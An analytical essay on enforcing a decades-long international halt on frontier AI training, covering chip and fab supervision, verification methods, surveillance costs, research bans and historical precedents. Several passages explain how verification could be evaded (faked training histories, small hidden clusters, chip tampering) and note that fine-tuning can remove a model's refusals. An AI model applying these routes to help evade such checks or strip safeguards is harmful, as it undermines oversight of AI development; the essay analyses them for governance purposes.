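Governments could reserve some chip production for emulation. The draft's cap would allow this because it leaves room for approved uses, but the same chips can train AI. Ten million H100s in one emulation project could repeat Grok 4's training run in about a day and a half if their owners seized control of them. The site would be extremely dangerous to leave unguarded, so it would need protection from its own government as well as from outsiders.

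Chips specialised for simulating brains might be less useful for training today's models. But designing them would preserve the skills that a freeze is meant to suppress, and the chips might suit AI that learns in a more brain-like way. Simplifying the emulation instead has a similar drawback. As Gwern notes, emulation and AI built from algorithms lie on a continuum, and researchers who learn which parts of the brain they can replace with simple programs are also learning how to build AI.

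Governments could also save the existing chips until scientists have finished mapping a brain. But thirty years of wear might leave only about 6 million H100-equivalents, too few for a single emulation at 10^22 operations a second. They could instead resume hardware progress once the mapping was nearly complete, but illicit developers would benefit too. Raising human intelligence through biotechnology, which Yudkowsky and Soares now favour, would avoid most of this conflict.

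### Supervised fabs or dismantled ones

The MIRI draft would keep fabs open under supervision. Monitoring would run from the production of memory and processors until the finished chips are in a registered data centre. Any plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Scher and colleagues treat equipment more strictly than chips because a chip lasts only a few years, while a fab can supply new ones for much longer. Members could normally buy chips from one another, but transferring chipmaking equipment would need the consent of the whole Executive Council, to keep a country from joining, building up an industry and then leaving.

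Supervision preserves the benefits of AI and gives countries a reason to join, but it leaves them with the chips they would need to break out. A government with 5 million H100-equivalents could expel the inspectors and repeat Grok 4's training run in about three days. It could finish a run a hundred times larger in about nine months. Other states would have to disable the chips within that time.

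Dismantling both the chips and the fabs would lengthen the breakout time to perhaps a decade. Scher and colleagues doubt that the extra time is worth losing all AI chips, since they think inspectors can monitor the chips. Their reasoning is strongest for a halt of a few years. Over thirty years, some government is much more likely to expel its inspectors, so a long breakout time becomes more valuable.

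Dismantling would hinder a covert project much less. Anyone who had hidden 130,000 H100s could still repeat Grok 4's training run in about fifteen weeks, even if every declared chip were dismantled. The estimate of a decade also assumes that algorithms stop improving. If they keep improving, a defector could use older and simpler chips, which are easier to manufacture.

Capping chip production below the replacement rate would be a compromise. The stock of chips would shrink each year, while a few jointly supervised fabs would preserve the skills needed to expand production later. Those skills would matter particularly for brain emulation. If governments had dismantled the whole industry, it might take a decade to build a computer that could run a finished brain map, and the countries rebuilding their fabs for that purpose would also regain the ability to train dangerous AI.

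## The surveillance needed as forbidden training gets smaller

Even if every fab were supervised, governments would have to monitor how people use the chips they already have. How much this monitoring intrudes on ordinary life depends on how much hardware a forbidden training run needs. The table compares four sizes of site, assuming that chips reach 40% of their rated speed and that every site except the home computer draws 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

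| Site | H100-equivalents | Power | Operations in three months | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigawatt data centre | 625,000 | 1,000 megawatts | 2 × 10^27 | 5 days |
| Building with a few thousand chips | 3,000 | 5 megawatts | 9 × 10^24 | 3 years |
| Rack at the draft's registration limit | 16 | 25 kilowatts | 5 × 10^22 | 500 years |
| Home computer with a top gaming card | one third | about 0.5 kilowatts | 10^21 | 24,000 years |

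### What gives each site away

The electricity supply of a gigawatt data centre is almost impossible to hide. According to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, another page of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, an advanced chip uses about as much power as an average American home. A large site therefore needs its own transmission lines, and it gives off heat that satellites can detect. Putting the site underground would not hide its power supply. By the supplement's estimate, the diesel generators at Cheyenne Mountain, an American military bunker, could run about 10,000 advanced chips and would burn a tanker truckload of fuel every day.

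Large projects also involve many people who might reveal them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) counted the contributors named in the papers on three leading models and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. These counts leave out most of the people who built the data centres.

American and Chinese intelligence agencies could do most of the monitoring at this scale with satellites they already have. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* calls such methods "national technical means", because they need little or no access from the country under suspicion. Inspections would also be cheap. If all of the roughly 50 million H100-equivalents likely to exist by the end of 2026 were in gigawatt sites, there would be 80 sites to inspect. A permanent team of twenty inspectors at each, at $200,000 a person, would cost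 $320 million a year. Private citizens would hardly notice this surveillance, though companies would worry about their trade secrets.

A building with 3,000 chips draws about as much power as a large hospital. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that AI training cannot be told apart from climate simulation or financial modelling by power use alone, and that nobody has published a false-alarm rate for detecting training this way. Purchases are a better clue, since the chips would cost about $93 million at the draft's price. Chip sellers, electricity companies and cloud providers would have to report to the authorities, and universities and businesses would have to explain what they were computing. The whole stock of chips would fill about 17,000 buildings of this size. Sending a team of four to each building for a week twice a year would take about 3,000 inspectors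 and cost $600 million a year.

A rack of sixteen chips uses about as much electricity as twenty homes, which is normal for a restaurant or a workshop. One or two people could run it, so there might be no one to inform on them. The main evidence would be the record of who bought the chips. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect that malicious actors could still obtain small amounts of unregistered computing power under the system they propose.

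Their arithmetic for random checks shows why small diversions are hard to catch. If inspectors check a fraction p of all chips and someone has tampered with or diverted n of them, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Aarne and Petrie use random sampling to test newly made security devices, but it works equally well for checking that registered chips are where they should be. Checking one chip in a thousand gives a 63% chance of catching a diversion of 1,000 chips, but only a 1.6% chance of catching a diversion of 16 chips. To have a 95% chance of catching the smaller diversion, inspectors would have to check about one chip in six, or more than 8 million chips in a stock of 50 million.

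A home computer that trains a model day and night uses less power than a small electric heater. Its owner may have bought it for games, and can train the model without staff or sending anything over the internet. Inspectors could reliably find out what the computer is doing only by monitoring the machine itself or watching the owner use it. If two inspectors visited each of 100 million homes for an hour every year, the inspections would take about 125,000 people and cost $25 billion a year, which rich countries could afford. But a three-month training run could start and finish between visits, so the inspections would catch very little illicit training despite greatly invading people's privacy.

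Current proposals also leave out these machines. Baker and colleagues cover only the use of thousands of chips for several months, partly because covering anything smaller would mean intruding on consumer hardware. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that training spread over many small sites also weakens any threshold based on the size of a single cluster and is harder to detect.

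As algorithms improve, a given training run moves down the table. Moving from the gigawatt site to the building requires a gain of about 200-fold, which would take 29 years if algorithms improve 1.2-fold a year and 11 years at 1.6-fold. Over a thirty-year halt, surveillance would have to extend down about one row at the slower rate and nearly three rows, to the home computer, at the faster rate.

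Hardware progress makes the hardware in each row harder to detect. If energy efficiency kept improving at the recent rate for ten years, the computing power of the sixteen-chip rack would need 1 to 2 kilowatts, about as much as a kettle. If chip designs were frozen, it would still need 25 kilowatts.

### How the main verification methods work

**Inspection** is the most straightforward method, and Ansari rates it as usable now. Inspectors count the chips, seal or photograph them, and come back to check that nobody has moved them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has decades of experience with similar work, and *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines which of its tools would carry over to AI. But inspectors cannot tell by looking at a running chip whether it is training a model or running one, and they would need to know because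 the MIRI draft allows people to run existing models.

Inspectors could look for forbidden training in records of chip use. Cloud companies already log how many chips each customer uses and for how long, though these logs don't cover privately owned hardware. During training, a developer could save copies of the model's weights at regular intervals, along with the data used in between. An inspector would then rerun the training for a few randomly chosen intervals on trusted chips and check that the resulting weights roughly match the saved copies. Ansari thinks this method still needs research, because a cheat might be able to construct a false training history that passes.

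Checking declared work does not reveal undeclared work, so Baker and colleagues propose attaching power meters and other sensors to the chips. Inspectors could then estimate how much computing a site did and compare it with the declared total. But a small error in the estimate could hide a forbidden training run. In a gigawatt data centre, 1% of the capacity is 6,250 H100-equivalents, which could perform 2 × 10^25 operations in three months, twenty times the draft's limit. Baker and colleagues accept that these devices suit situations where a small undeclared fraction is not a major concern, probably the early years of an agreement.

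**Neutral data centres** are meant to let inspectors check sensitive work without learning its contents. The scheme in Harack, Trager and colleagues' *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) has four steps:

1. Devices in the developer's data centre turn the data and code passing through it into short strings called cryptographic commitments. A commitment reveals nothing about the data, but nobody can later substitute different data without the mismatch showing.
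2. The developer sends the real data, in encrypted form, to a separate data centre that both countries have built and guard together.
3. Computers there check the data against the commitments and test whether the work followed the rules.
4. Only the result leaves the building.

The commitments could come from security features that some AI chips already have or from new devices in the network. Harack and colleagues think developers could design, build and install such devices in as little as several months of focused effort, but say many questions remain about cost and difficulty at scale.

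**Mechanisms built into chips** could do the most and are the furthest from being ready. A chip could count its own operations, or need a licence that expires unless a regulator renews it. In one design that Ansari describes, thousands of small circuits spread across the chip each check the licence and shut down part of the chip when it expires. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another design would slow an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal speed.

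Checking a chip's location is easier. Trusted servers send the chip a coded question and time the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. These timing checks would help show that a chip had left the country, but not that it had moved within a city.

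Chip security features also have a poor record. Baker and colleagues report that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's technologies for protecting data and verifying a chip's software. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's certified security modules. A government with its own chip laboratories would be a much more capable attacker.

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
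|---|---|---|
| Site inspection | Usable now | Labour, and gaps between visits |
| Cloud companies' records | Usable now | Miss privately owned chips |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Usable now | Nobody knows how reliable they would be |
| Location checks | Near-term | Too coarse to show small movements |
| Sensors and network devices | Months to years of development | Margin of error |
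| Repeating parts of a training run | Needs research | False histories |
| Metering and licences in chips | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to spread | Old chips, and tampering by states |

Baker and colleagues would combine methods into six layers: security features in chips, network devices, sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer has to establish that declared work happened as described, that it followed the rules, that declared data centres did nothing else, and that no hidden data centres exist. A cheat would target whichever of these is easiest to fake, so a layer is only as reliable as its weakest check. The layers also protect one another. For example, tampering with chips requires engineers, and one of them might report it.

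Harack and colleagues judge that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. They reach this conclusion even when they assume that algorithms improve quickly and that developers can train large models across several sites. But the conclusion depends on governments wanting verification to work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly assumes committed support from key decision-makers. A halt that began immediately would at first have to rely on inspectors, informants and switching off chips whose use nobody could check.

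A hardware freeze would hinder the built-in mechanisms, because they need new chips. If governments allowed only enough production to replace worn-out chips, about 3.4 million H100-equivalents a year, replacing the whole stock would take about fifteen years. A sensible freeze would therefore ban faster designs but let manufacturers improve security features, though undeclared chips would never get those features.

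### The false-alarm problem

Suppose governments screened 100 million home computers for forbidden training, using a test that wrongly flags one innocent machine in a thousand. The test would flag about 100,000 innocent owners. If 100 machines were training forbidden models and the test caught 99 of them, only about one in a thousand flagged owners would be guilty.

At two working days per case, investigating the cases from a single round of screening would occupy about 900 investigators for a year. Detecting a three-month training run would require screening at least monthly, which would take about 11,000 investigators. Monthly screening would put 1.2 million innocent people under suspicion each year if its errors were random. If they were not, the same video editors, scientists and keen gamers would come under suspicion repeatedly.

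A follow-up test that wrongly flagged 1% of innocent machines would cut the number of innocent owners under suspicion to about 1,000, or roughly ten for each guilty one. This works only if the two tests make different mistakes. A power meter and software that measures graphics card use would both flag a computer that renders films all night.

An error rate of 0.1% is also optimistic. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic, but they were tested in cloud data centres where nobody was trying to fool them. If such a classifier wrongly flagged 5% of innocent owners' home computers, 5 million people would be falsely accused. Investigators could demand stronger evidence before acting, but then they would miss more illicit training, and a halt may fail if they miss many cases.

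False alarms are manageable for large sites. Screening 17,000 buildings with an error rate of 0.1% produces 17 false alarms, and inspectors could visit all 17 buildings within weeks.

### Bostrom's case for watching everyone

The best-known argument for surveillance of whole populations is in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He imagines that physicists had found a way to make a nuclear explosion by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass. Almost anyone could then have destroyed a city, and among billions of people, some would have done so.

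Bostrom thinks civilisation could not survive such a discovery without the means to stop small groups before they act and to make states cooperate. Governments might try to hold back the technology or change what people want, but neither is likely to be completely reliable. The remaining option is preventive policing so thorough that hardly anyone could prepare an attack unseen, and global governance to ensure every country carries it out.

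As an extreme example, Bostrom describes a "freedom tag" that everyone would wear around the neck. Its cameras and microphones would record constantly, software would interpret the recordings, and human officers would review anything suspicious. He put the cost at roughly 1% of world GDP, which is now more than $1 trillion a year.

Bostrom argues only that if a technology is destructive enough and easy enough to use, a society that refuses such surveillance may not survive. He does not recommend building this system, and he warns that it would risk totalitarianism even if its builders did not intend it.

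Dangerous AI that anyone could train at home would come close to meeting that condition. But training AI always requires a computer, whereas Bostrom had to allow for destructive technologies that use ordinary materials. Governments enforcing a halt could therefore monitor chips rather than people's whole lives. The MIRI draft would, however, let governments run existing AI models, which could interpret recordings far more cheaply than human officers, so a halt on training would do little to make mass surveillance harder.

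### The risk of permanent tyranny

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposes a pause, objects that the global institutions needed to enforce one would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent worldwide tyranny. Belrose considers such a tyranny an existential catastrophe in itself, because humanity might never recover from it. As training gets cheaper, enforcement has to reach smaller machines (see the table of sites). It also has to reach every country, so dissidents would have nowhere to flee and no rival power could overthrow the enforcers.

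Matthew Barnett (not the MIRI researcher of the same surname) argues in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that an indefinite pause would be substantially worse than a brief one and would probably do more harm than good.

One reply is that the enforcers' authority can be narrow. Baker and colleagues would limit verification to large-scale computing and require several parties to approve any use of an enforcement tool. In the neutral data centre, inspectors would learn little beyond whether someone had broken the rules. The MIRI draft exempts home computers. These limits are reassuring while dangerous training needs thousands of chips. Once it needs far fewer, officials would have to choose between respecting the limits and enforcing the halt.

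Some defenders of a halt would instead build the control into the chips. Powerful chips, perhaps those costing more than $1,000, would run only software with an approved digital signature, so no one would need to see what the owner was doing. Phones and game consoles already work much like this, and few people find them oppressive.

People who dislike those restrictions can buy an ordinary PC, which weakens the comparison. If the law required signed software, whoever approved it would decide what everyone's computer could do. Ansari raises a similar concern that many states would refuse to let a single authority control remote off-switches. Dividing control among several governments would make abuse harder, though Ansari notes that nobody has worked out the details. Requiring signed software would also do nothing about the gaming cards already in people's homes.

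The most promising response is to hold back progress in algorithms and hardware, so that home computers never become able to train a dangerous model and governments never need to monitor them. The next table shows how long that could work, measured as the time until one high-end gaming card could train a dangerous model in three months. It assumes that such a model now needs 10^26 operations.

| Algorithmic gain a year | Hardware frozen | Gaming cards improve by a third each year |
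|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 63 years | 24 years |
| 1.6 | 24 years | 15 years |
| 3.0 | 10 years | 8 years |

If algorithms improve slowly, a thirty-year halt can avoid monitoring homes only if hardware is also frozen. If they improve quickly, a hardware freeze delays the need for home monitoring by only a couple of years. A single card's limited memory might delay it further, while a new kind of learning algorithm could make it necessary much sooner.

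Slowing algorithmic progress would also burden freedom, because it means restricting what researchers may do and publish, but it would affect thousands of people rather than hundreds of millions. Belrose's objection is strongest against a halt that lets both trends continue and tries to compensate with surveillance.

Some supporters also think the danger of tyranny is small because people and governments would abandon the halt before accepting monitoring on Bostrom's scale. They may be right, but then the halt would end just when dangerous training had become cheap. Baker and colleagues think preventing violations indefinitely is probably unviable, and see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced AI while societies prepare defences. This approach suits a halt with a definite purpose, such as waiting for brain emulation, only if that purpose is achieved in time.

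### What decades would do to the inspectors

If a halt succeeded, inspectors would have almost no violations to find, and people often miss things they rarely see. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that volunteers searching cluttered images for objects missed 7% of them when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. An inspector might visit data centres for an entire career without encountering a real violation. Agencies can counter this with planted violations and surprise tests, but they have to keep paying for them.

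Routine also leads inspectors to keep looking where they have always looked. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited declared facilities at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, while Iraq pursued a secret weapons programme in other buildings on the same site. Their job at the time was to check what Iraq declared.

Budgets tend to shrink when nothing goes wrong. From the mid-1980s, IAEA members held the agency's regular budget almost flat in real terms for nearly two decades, even though it had a growing amount of nuclear material to check. Governments funding an AI inspectorate would face the same temptation, and the growth in its workload would be worse because cheaper training would add smaller and more numerous sites. Going from 3,000-chip buildings to 16-chip racks would multiply the number of possible sites by almost 200.

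The monitoring tools would also become less reliable with age. Engineers can often fix software with an update, but they usually cannot repair a flaw in a chip's circuits. Ansari notes that if someone breaks the encryption built into a chip's hardware, the only remedy is to replace the chip. A chip installed in the fifth year of a halt may still be running in the twenty-fifth, giving attackers twenty years to study it. Sensors that recognise today's training methods might also miss new ones, and inspectors would struggle to know what to look for without legal frontier research to learn from.

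AI could also weaken the parts of verification that rely on people. Baker and colleagues point out that as AI systems take over more of the engineering, a secret project needs fewer staff, so there are fewer potential whistleblowers. Existing models can already do much of this work, and they would remain available during a halt.

The inspectorate would accumulate records of who owns powerful computers, where the machines are and what they are used for. Even carefully controlled agencies misuse such information. In 2013 the inspector general of the National Security Agency, which runs American electronic surveillance, told Congress of twelve cases since 2003 in which staff had deliberately abused its systems, in several cases to spy on partners or former partners. The larger danger is that a government could use the records for a new purpose, such as finding journalists or political opponents.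 A thirty-year halt would span at least seven American presidential elections, and every new administration would inherit the data.

Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that monitoring individual requests to AI models affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring training runs does, and that the law on it is underdeveloped. Inspectors could reduce the risk to privacy by deleting records after a fixed period and keeping only the results of their checks. But they could not then search old records if a new detection method or an informant who came forward late gave them reason to.

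## Controlling expertise and publication for decades

Chip monitoring can work for decades only if dangerous training continues to require many chips. The MIRI draft therefore restricts research as well as hardware. Scher and colleagues call research bans controversial and normally a bad idea, but they think a halt would fail without one.

Their main reason is that the training compute needed for a given ability falls steadily. At the historical rate, 16 chips could do in eight years what takes 100,000 chips today, and inspectors would struggle to find so few. Sudden advances are harder to handle because they come with little warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which is about two years of progress at once. They expect entirely different kinds of AI to need far less still.

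### What the draft forbids

The draft would restrict research into better methods of training general-purpose AI, ways of training it outside monitored facilities, and improvements in the design and manufacture of AI chips. A Research Controls division would sort this research into "controlled" work, which governments would have to monitor and report, and "banned" work. Nobody could fund, host, teach or publish banned research, or supply chips for it. The ban would still apply if a company in one country hired someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Work on applications such as drug discovery or climate modelling would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

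Officials would have to redraw the boundary whenever the field changed. As with the compute thresholds, they could make urgent changes immediately, but the United States or China could block lasting changes and so keep a promising new method legal. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, a majority of a fifteen-member council would be enough to change the boundary.

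How intrusive the ban would be depends on how many people it covers. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement estimates that hundreds or low thousands of people have the skills to improve AI algorithms. Scher and colleagues give a range of figures for wider and wider groups. The last column of the table shows how many officials it would take to interview everyone in each group twice a year, if each interview took two officials a working day.

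| Group | People | Interviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Those whom one head of an AI lab would trust to build a frontier model | under 150 | 3 |
| Technical staff of the top AI companies | about 5,000 | 90 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | about 70,000 | 1,300 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | about 1 million | 18,000 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | millions or tens of millions | 180,000 for every 10 million |

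Governments could easily keep in touch with 5,000 people, and the draft concentrates on those who have worked on restricted topics or now work close to them. American and Chinese officials would interview these people and keep track of where they work, and each person's home government could observe the interviews. Auditors from both countries would work inside organisations whose work is hard to tell apart from banned research. Whistleblowers would get legal protection, and asylum for themselves and their families if they needed it.

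A list of approved methods would help detect banned research without relying on anyone to disclose it. Developers who train models with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to use methods on the list, so an unfamiliar method in one of these runs would be evidence that someone had done banned research. The list would also remove much of the commercial reason to invent new methods, since nobody could legally use them in a large model. But it would not cover experiments as small as those that introduced the Transformer.

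These checks should work well against large organisations, but Scher and colleagues admit that a search for a new kind of AI might involve only a few researchers with ordinary computers. An agency might not know that such a group existed, and interviews would expose it only if a member told the truth.

Most researchers would probably obey the law, as the supplement argues, and many would want other work. Scher and colleagues point to the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs. Paying 5,000 AI researchers $1 million a year each to work on something else would cost $5 billion, about half a percent of what the world spends on AI chips and data centres. The draft calls for penalties strong enough to deter the few who would otherwise persist. A footnote suggests that governments consider treating the deliberate pursuit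 of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

### Secrecy laws for nuclear weapons

American law has treated some knowledge as dangerous since the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Information about the design of nuclear weapons is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment someone creates it, even if its creator is a private citizen who has never seen a government document.

At first the government could enforce restrictions on publication. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission persuaded *Scientific American* to change the physicist Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb, and the magazine burned the 3,000 copies it had already printed.

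The government had less success in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how hydrogen bombs work. Morland had pieced it together from public sources. In March a federal judge issued an injunction against publication, but others then published similar information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine printed the article later that year. No higher court decided whether the born-secret rule violates the constitutional right to free speech.

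Secrecy may have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but it was never the only barrier. A reader of Morland's article still needed plutonium or enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. The need for computing power is a similar barrier in AI today, but the restrictions on AI research would matter most once dangerous training no longer required much computing power.

### The attempt to control cryptography

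Cryptography, the science of codes, is a closer parallel, because its products are ideas and software that anyone can copy. The National Security Agency (NSA) dominated the field in the United States until the 1970s. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a way for strangers to communicate secretly without first sharing a key. British government cryptographers had discovered the same principle a few years earlier, but keeping it secret did not stop others from finding it.

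In 1977 an NSA employee warned the IEEE, an engineers' society, that presenting cryptography research at a symposium might break arms export law. The symposium went ahead and the government took no action, according to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982). The NSA's director said the employee had acted on his own. The next year the US Patent Office ordered George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, to keep an encryption device secret or face up to two years in prison. The office withdrew the order within months, after public protests.

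The NSA had more success with voluntary review. From 1980 it invited researchers to send it their papers before publication. By 1982 it had reviewed about 46 and found security problems in two, which it resolved with the authors. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) reports that the arrangement was still running, that the NSA had requested few changes and that academic research seemed to have suffered no lasting harm.

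Wallerstein doubted that this would work elsewhere. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, hardly any of which caused concern. AI has tens of thousands of researchers, and under the MIRI draft a large share of papers on training methods would be a problem. The NSA worried that a single "blockbuster" paper might slip through, partly because authors sent their work to journals at the same time as they sent it to the agency. A halt has the same weakness, since one paper on a far more efficient method could undo years of successful review.

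Export controls on encryption lasted longer than the attempts to stop publication, but demand for encryption eventually ended them. According to New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars*, companies needed encryption once they had networked their computers. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released PGP, a program that let ordinary people encrypt their email. In 1993 the government proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted phone calls while letting officials with legal authority listen in. Only two of the 320 public comments were favourable, and in 1994 a researcher at AT&T showed how users could evade this access.

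In January 2000 the government gave up most of the controls. It let companies export almost any encryption product to private buyers without a licence, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000). Anyone could post open-source encryption code online as long as they told the government where to find it.

The retreat came 23 years after the symposium, which is not much shorter than the halt that brain emulation might require. But strong encryption was freely available for the last nine of those years. The controls probably delayed its use in ordinary products more than they delayed knowledge of how it worked. AI already has the mass market that cryptography lacked in 1977, so AI companies could lobby against research controls from the first day.

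### The pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function experiments give a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily, so that scientists can study the danger. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause halted 21 projects, but officials later exempted ten of them. In December 2017 they replaced the pause with case-by-case review. President Trump ordered a new pause in May 2025.

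The 2014 pause was effective where it applied, because academic virologists depend on government grants. The government could only ask researchers with other funding to join. Companies fund most frontier AI research, so cutting off grants would barely affect it. Exemptions could also weaken a long halt. Officials exempted nearly half the paused projects within three years, even though the pause was temporary and the risk was widely known.

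### Whether the expertise would fade

Even if governments could not suppress knowledge, people might lose the ability to use it. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, argue that the world could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons, because building them takes skills that nobody has written down. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* explains the distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge that underlies this argument. Explicit knowledge consists of words or symbols that people can store and copy. Tacit knowledge has not been put into words, and perhaps cannot be, so people usually have to learn it from someone who has it or by trial and error.

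The best evidence for MacKenzie and Spinardi's view comes from countries that tried to copy the first American bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the bomb and a sketch with measurements. Soviet scientists still took four years to build their own, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Part of the delay came from the struggle to make plutonium in a country ruined by war. But Britain also took longer than the Americans had, although several British scientists had worked on the American project.

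The skills were still scarce fifty years later. Weapons designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that computer programs of up to a million lines could not replace human judgement, and the United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers. If these designers died without training successors, a later generation would have to relearn much of the craft.

MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that someone willing to take short cuts might still build a crude bomb fairly quickly. In the 1960s the American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked three young physicists with no experience of nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified information. They succeeded in about three years. Their story, told in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, suggests that newcomers lack the skills to build a bomb more than the skills to design one.

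Machine learning depends much less on unwritten skills. Its methods are in papers and textbooks, and anyone can download and run working code, such as that for the $73 nanochat. Trial and error is also easier, because a small experiment can produce a result within hours, while a bomb designer may need a nuclear test. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, compared with the four years the Soviet Union needed.

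Even so, some of the skill is tacit. Large training runs go wrong in ways that are hard to diagnose, which may be why the lab head in the table would trust so few people with one. Lacking this skill would hinder a government trying to restart frontier training on 100,000 chips after twenty idle years. It would matter much less to a project with a few hundred chips, the kind that better algorithms make dangerous.

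Thirty years is also too short for the experts to die out. A researcher who is 30 when the halt begins will be 60 when it ends, and may remember enough to teach others. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of skills as one part of dismantling a system of materials, institutions and beliefs about the value of nuclear weapons. Doing the same for AI would mean closing the laboratories and ending the prestige of building more capable models, while keeping enough experts to staff the inspectorate.

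### AI systems that hold the expertise

The argument that skills will fade during a moratorium overlooks the skills of AI systems. These systems now write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do part of the research. They have learned from far more papers and programs than any person could read, and they can diagnose a failed training run or suggest the next experiment. An AI system can therefore give a novice much of the practical guidance that once had to come from an experienced colleague. Its weights can be stored on a portable drive and copied in minutes, so its expertise can remain available after human researchers retire.

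When Scher and colleagues published their draft in November 2025, they thought existing systems did not obviously seem able to speed up the development of superintelligence much, so they focused on training and left people free to run the models they had. They warned that if AI systems could automate much of AI research, governments would have to control their use too, with more invasive measures. AI systems are now much closer to that point, so a halt that began today would need controls that the draft mostly leaves out.

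The draft's limit on unregistered clusters would offer little protection here. The weights of the largest open models fill 13 H100s, so a cluster of sixteen could run one copy and leave three chips for experiments. Smaller models would need fewer chips. Interviews and employment records would not reveal a model doing research, and it might let two or three people do the work of a laboratory.

AI researchers would still need computing power to test their ideas, and a small cluster provides little of it, but many past discoveries did not require much. If AI systems raised algorithmic progress from 1.2-fold to 1.6-fold a year, any given efficiency gain would arrive in less than half the time.

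Enforcers could use the same AI systems to read every machine-learning paper before publication, which no government agency could have done in 1980, and to look for banned methods in the code of declared training runs. This would help with work that researchers submit or publish, but it would do little about a group that keeps its results secret.

### What a halt could do about released models

Nobody can recall a published model the way *Scientific American* recalled its magazine. Scher and colleagues accept that people will keep using open weights and aim only to prevent large modifications. Their draft limits further training to a tenth of the computing power it allows for new models, but sixteen H100s could reach that limit in about six months. The ban would therefore stop companies but not a patient group with an unregistered cluster. Smaller changes, such as removing a model's tendency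 to refuse dangerous requests, take far less computing power than the limit allows.

Governments could do more about models that people use over the internet. Many AI companies already watch for customers who want help with biological weapons, and they could watch for banned AI research in the same way. Scher and colleagues are unsure how complete the existing monitoring is, and requests for help with banned research look much like ordinary programming. Companies could refuse all requests for help with training methods, but that would also shut out students and safety researchers.

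Governments have the most control over models that companies have not released, which include the most capable ones. A halt could keep the weights of these models in guarded data centres or limit who may use the models. Open models soon catch up with private ones, so delaying the halt would put today's strongest research abilities permanently in public hands. Governments could ban the release of new weights before any wider agreement, and the ban would not require inspecting chips.

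Lowering the limit on clusters would help too. Scher and colleagues mention eight H100-equivalents as a possible alternative to 16. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, too little for the largest open models, although newer chips have more memory for the same computing power. Governments that wanted to restrict AI use as well as training would have to add a memory limit to the one on operations.

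### What the restrictions would cost

Research bans would take away a freedom that most democracies protect strongly. Under the MIRI draft, a professor could break the law by teaching a class, and a student by posting an idea online. In 1982 the National Academy of Sciences concluded that a policy of security through secrecy would chill research and eventually make the United States less secure, according to the National Research Council's history. The voluntary review of cryptography papers did no such damage, but researchers were free to ignore it. A ban enforced with prison sentences would deter people from legal work close to what is banned, especially if officials could change the rules overnight.

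Safety research would suffer because it uses the same methods as research that advances AI. Techniques that make a model follow instructions more reliably also make it more useful, and understanding how a model works can suggest ways to improve it. Davida objected to the review of cryptography papers on similar grounds, arguing that nobody could cleanly separate basic research from knowledge with direct uses. The draft would let safety researchers study existing models and train small ones freely. But Scher and colleagues want years of success in alignment research before the halt ends, and researchers would struggle to show that their methods work on systems more capable than any they are allowed to build. Officials could permit some of this work by using the "controlled" category generously.

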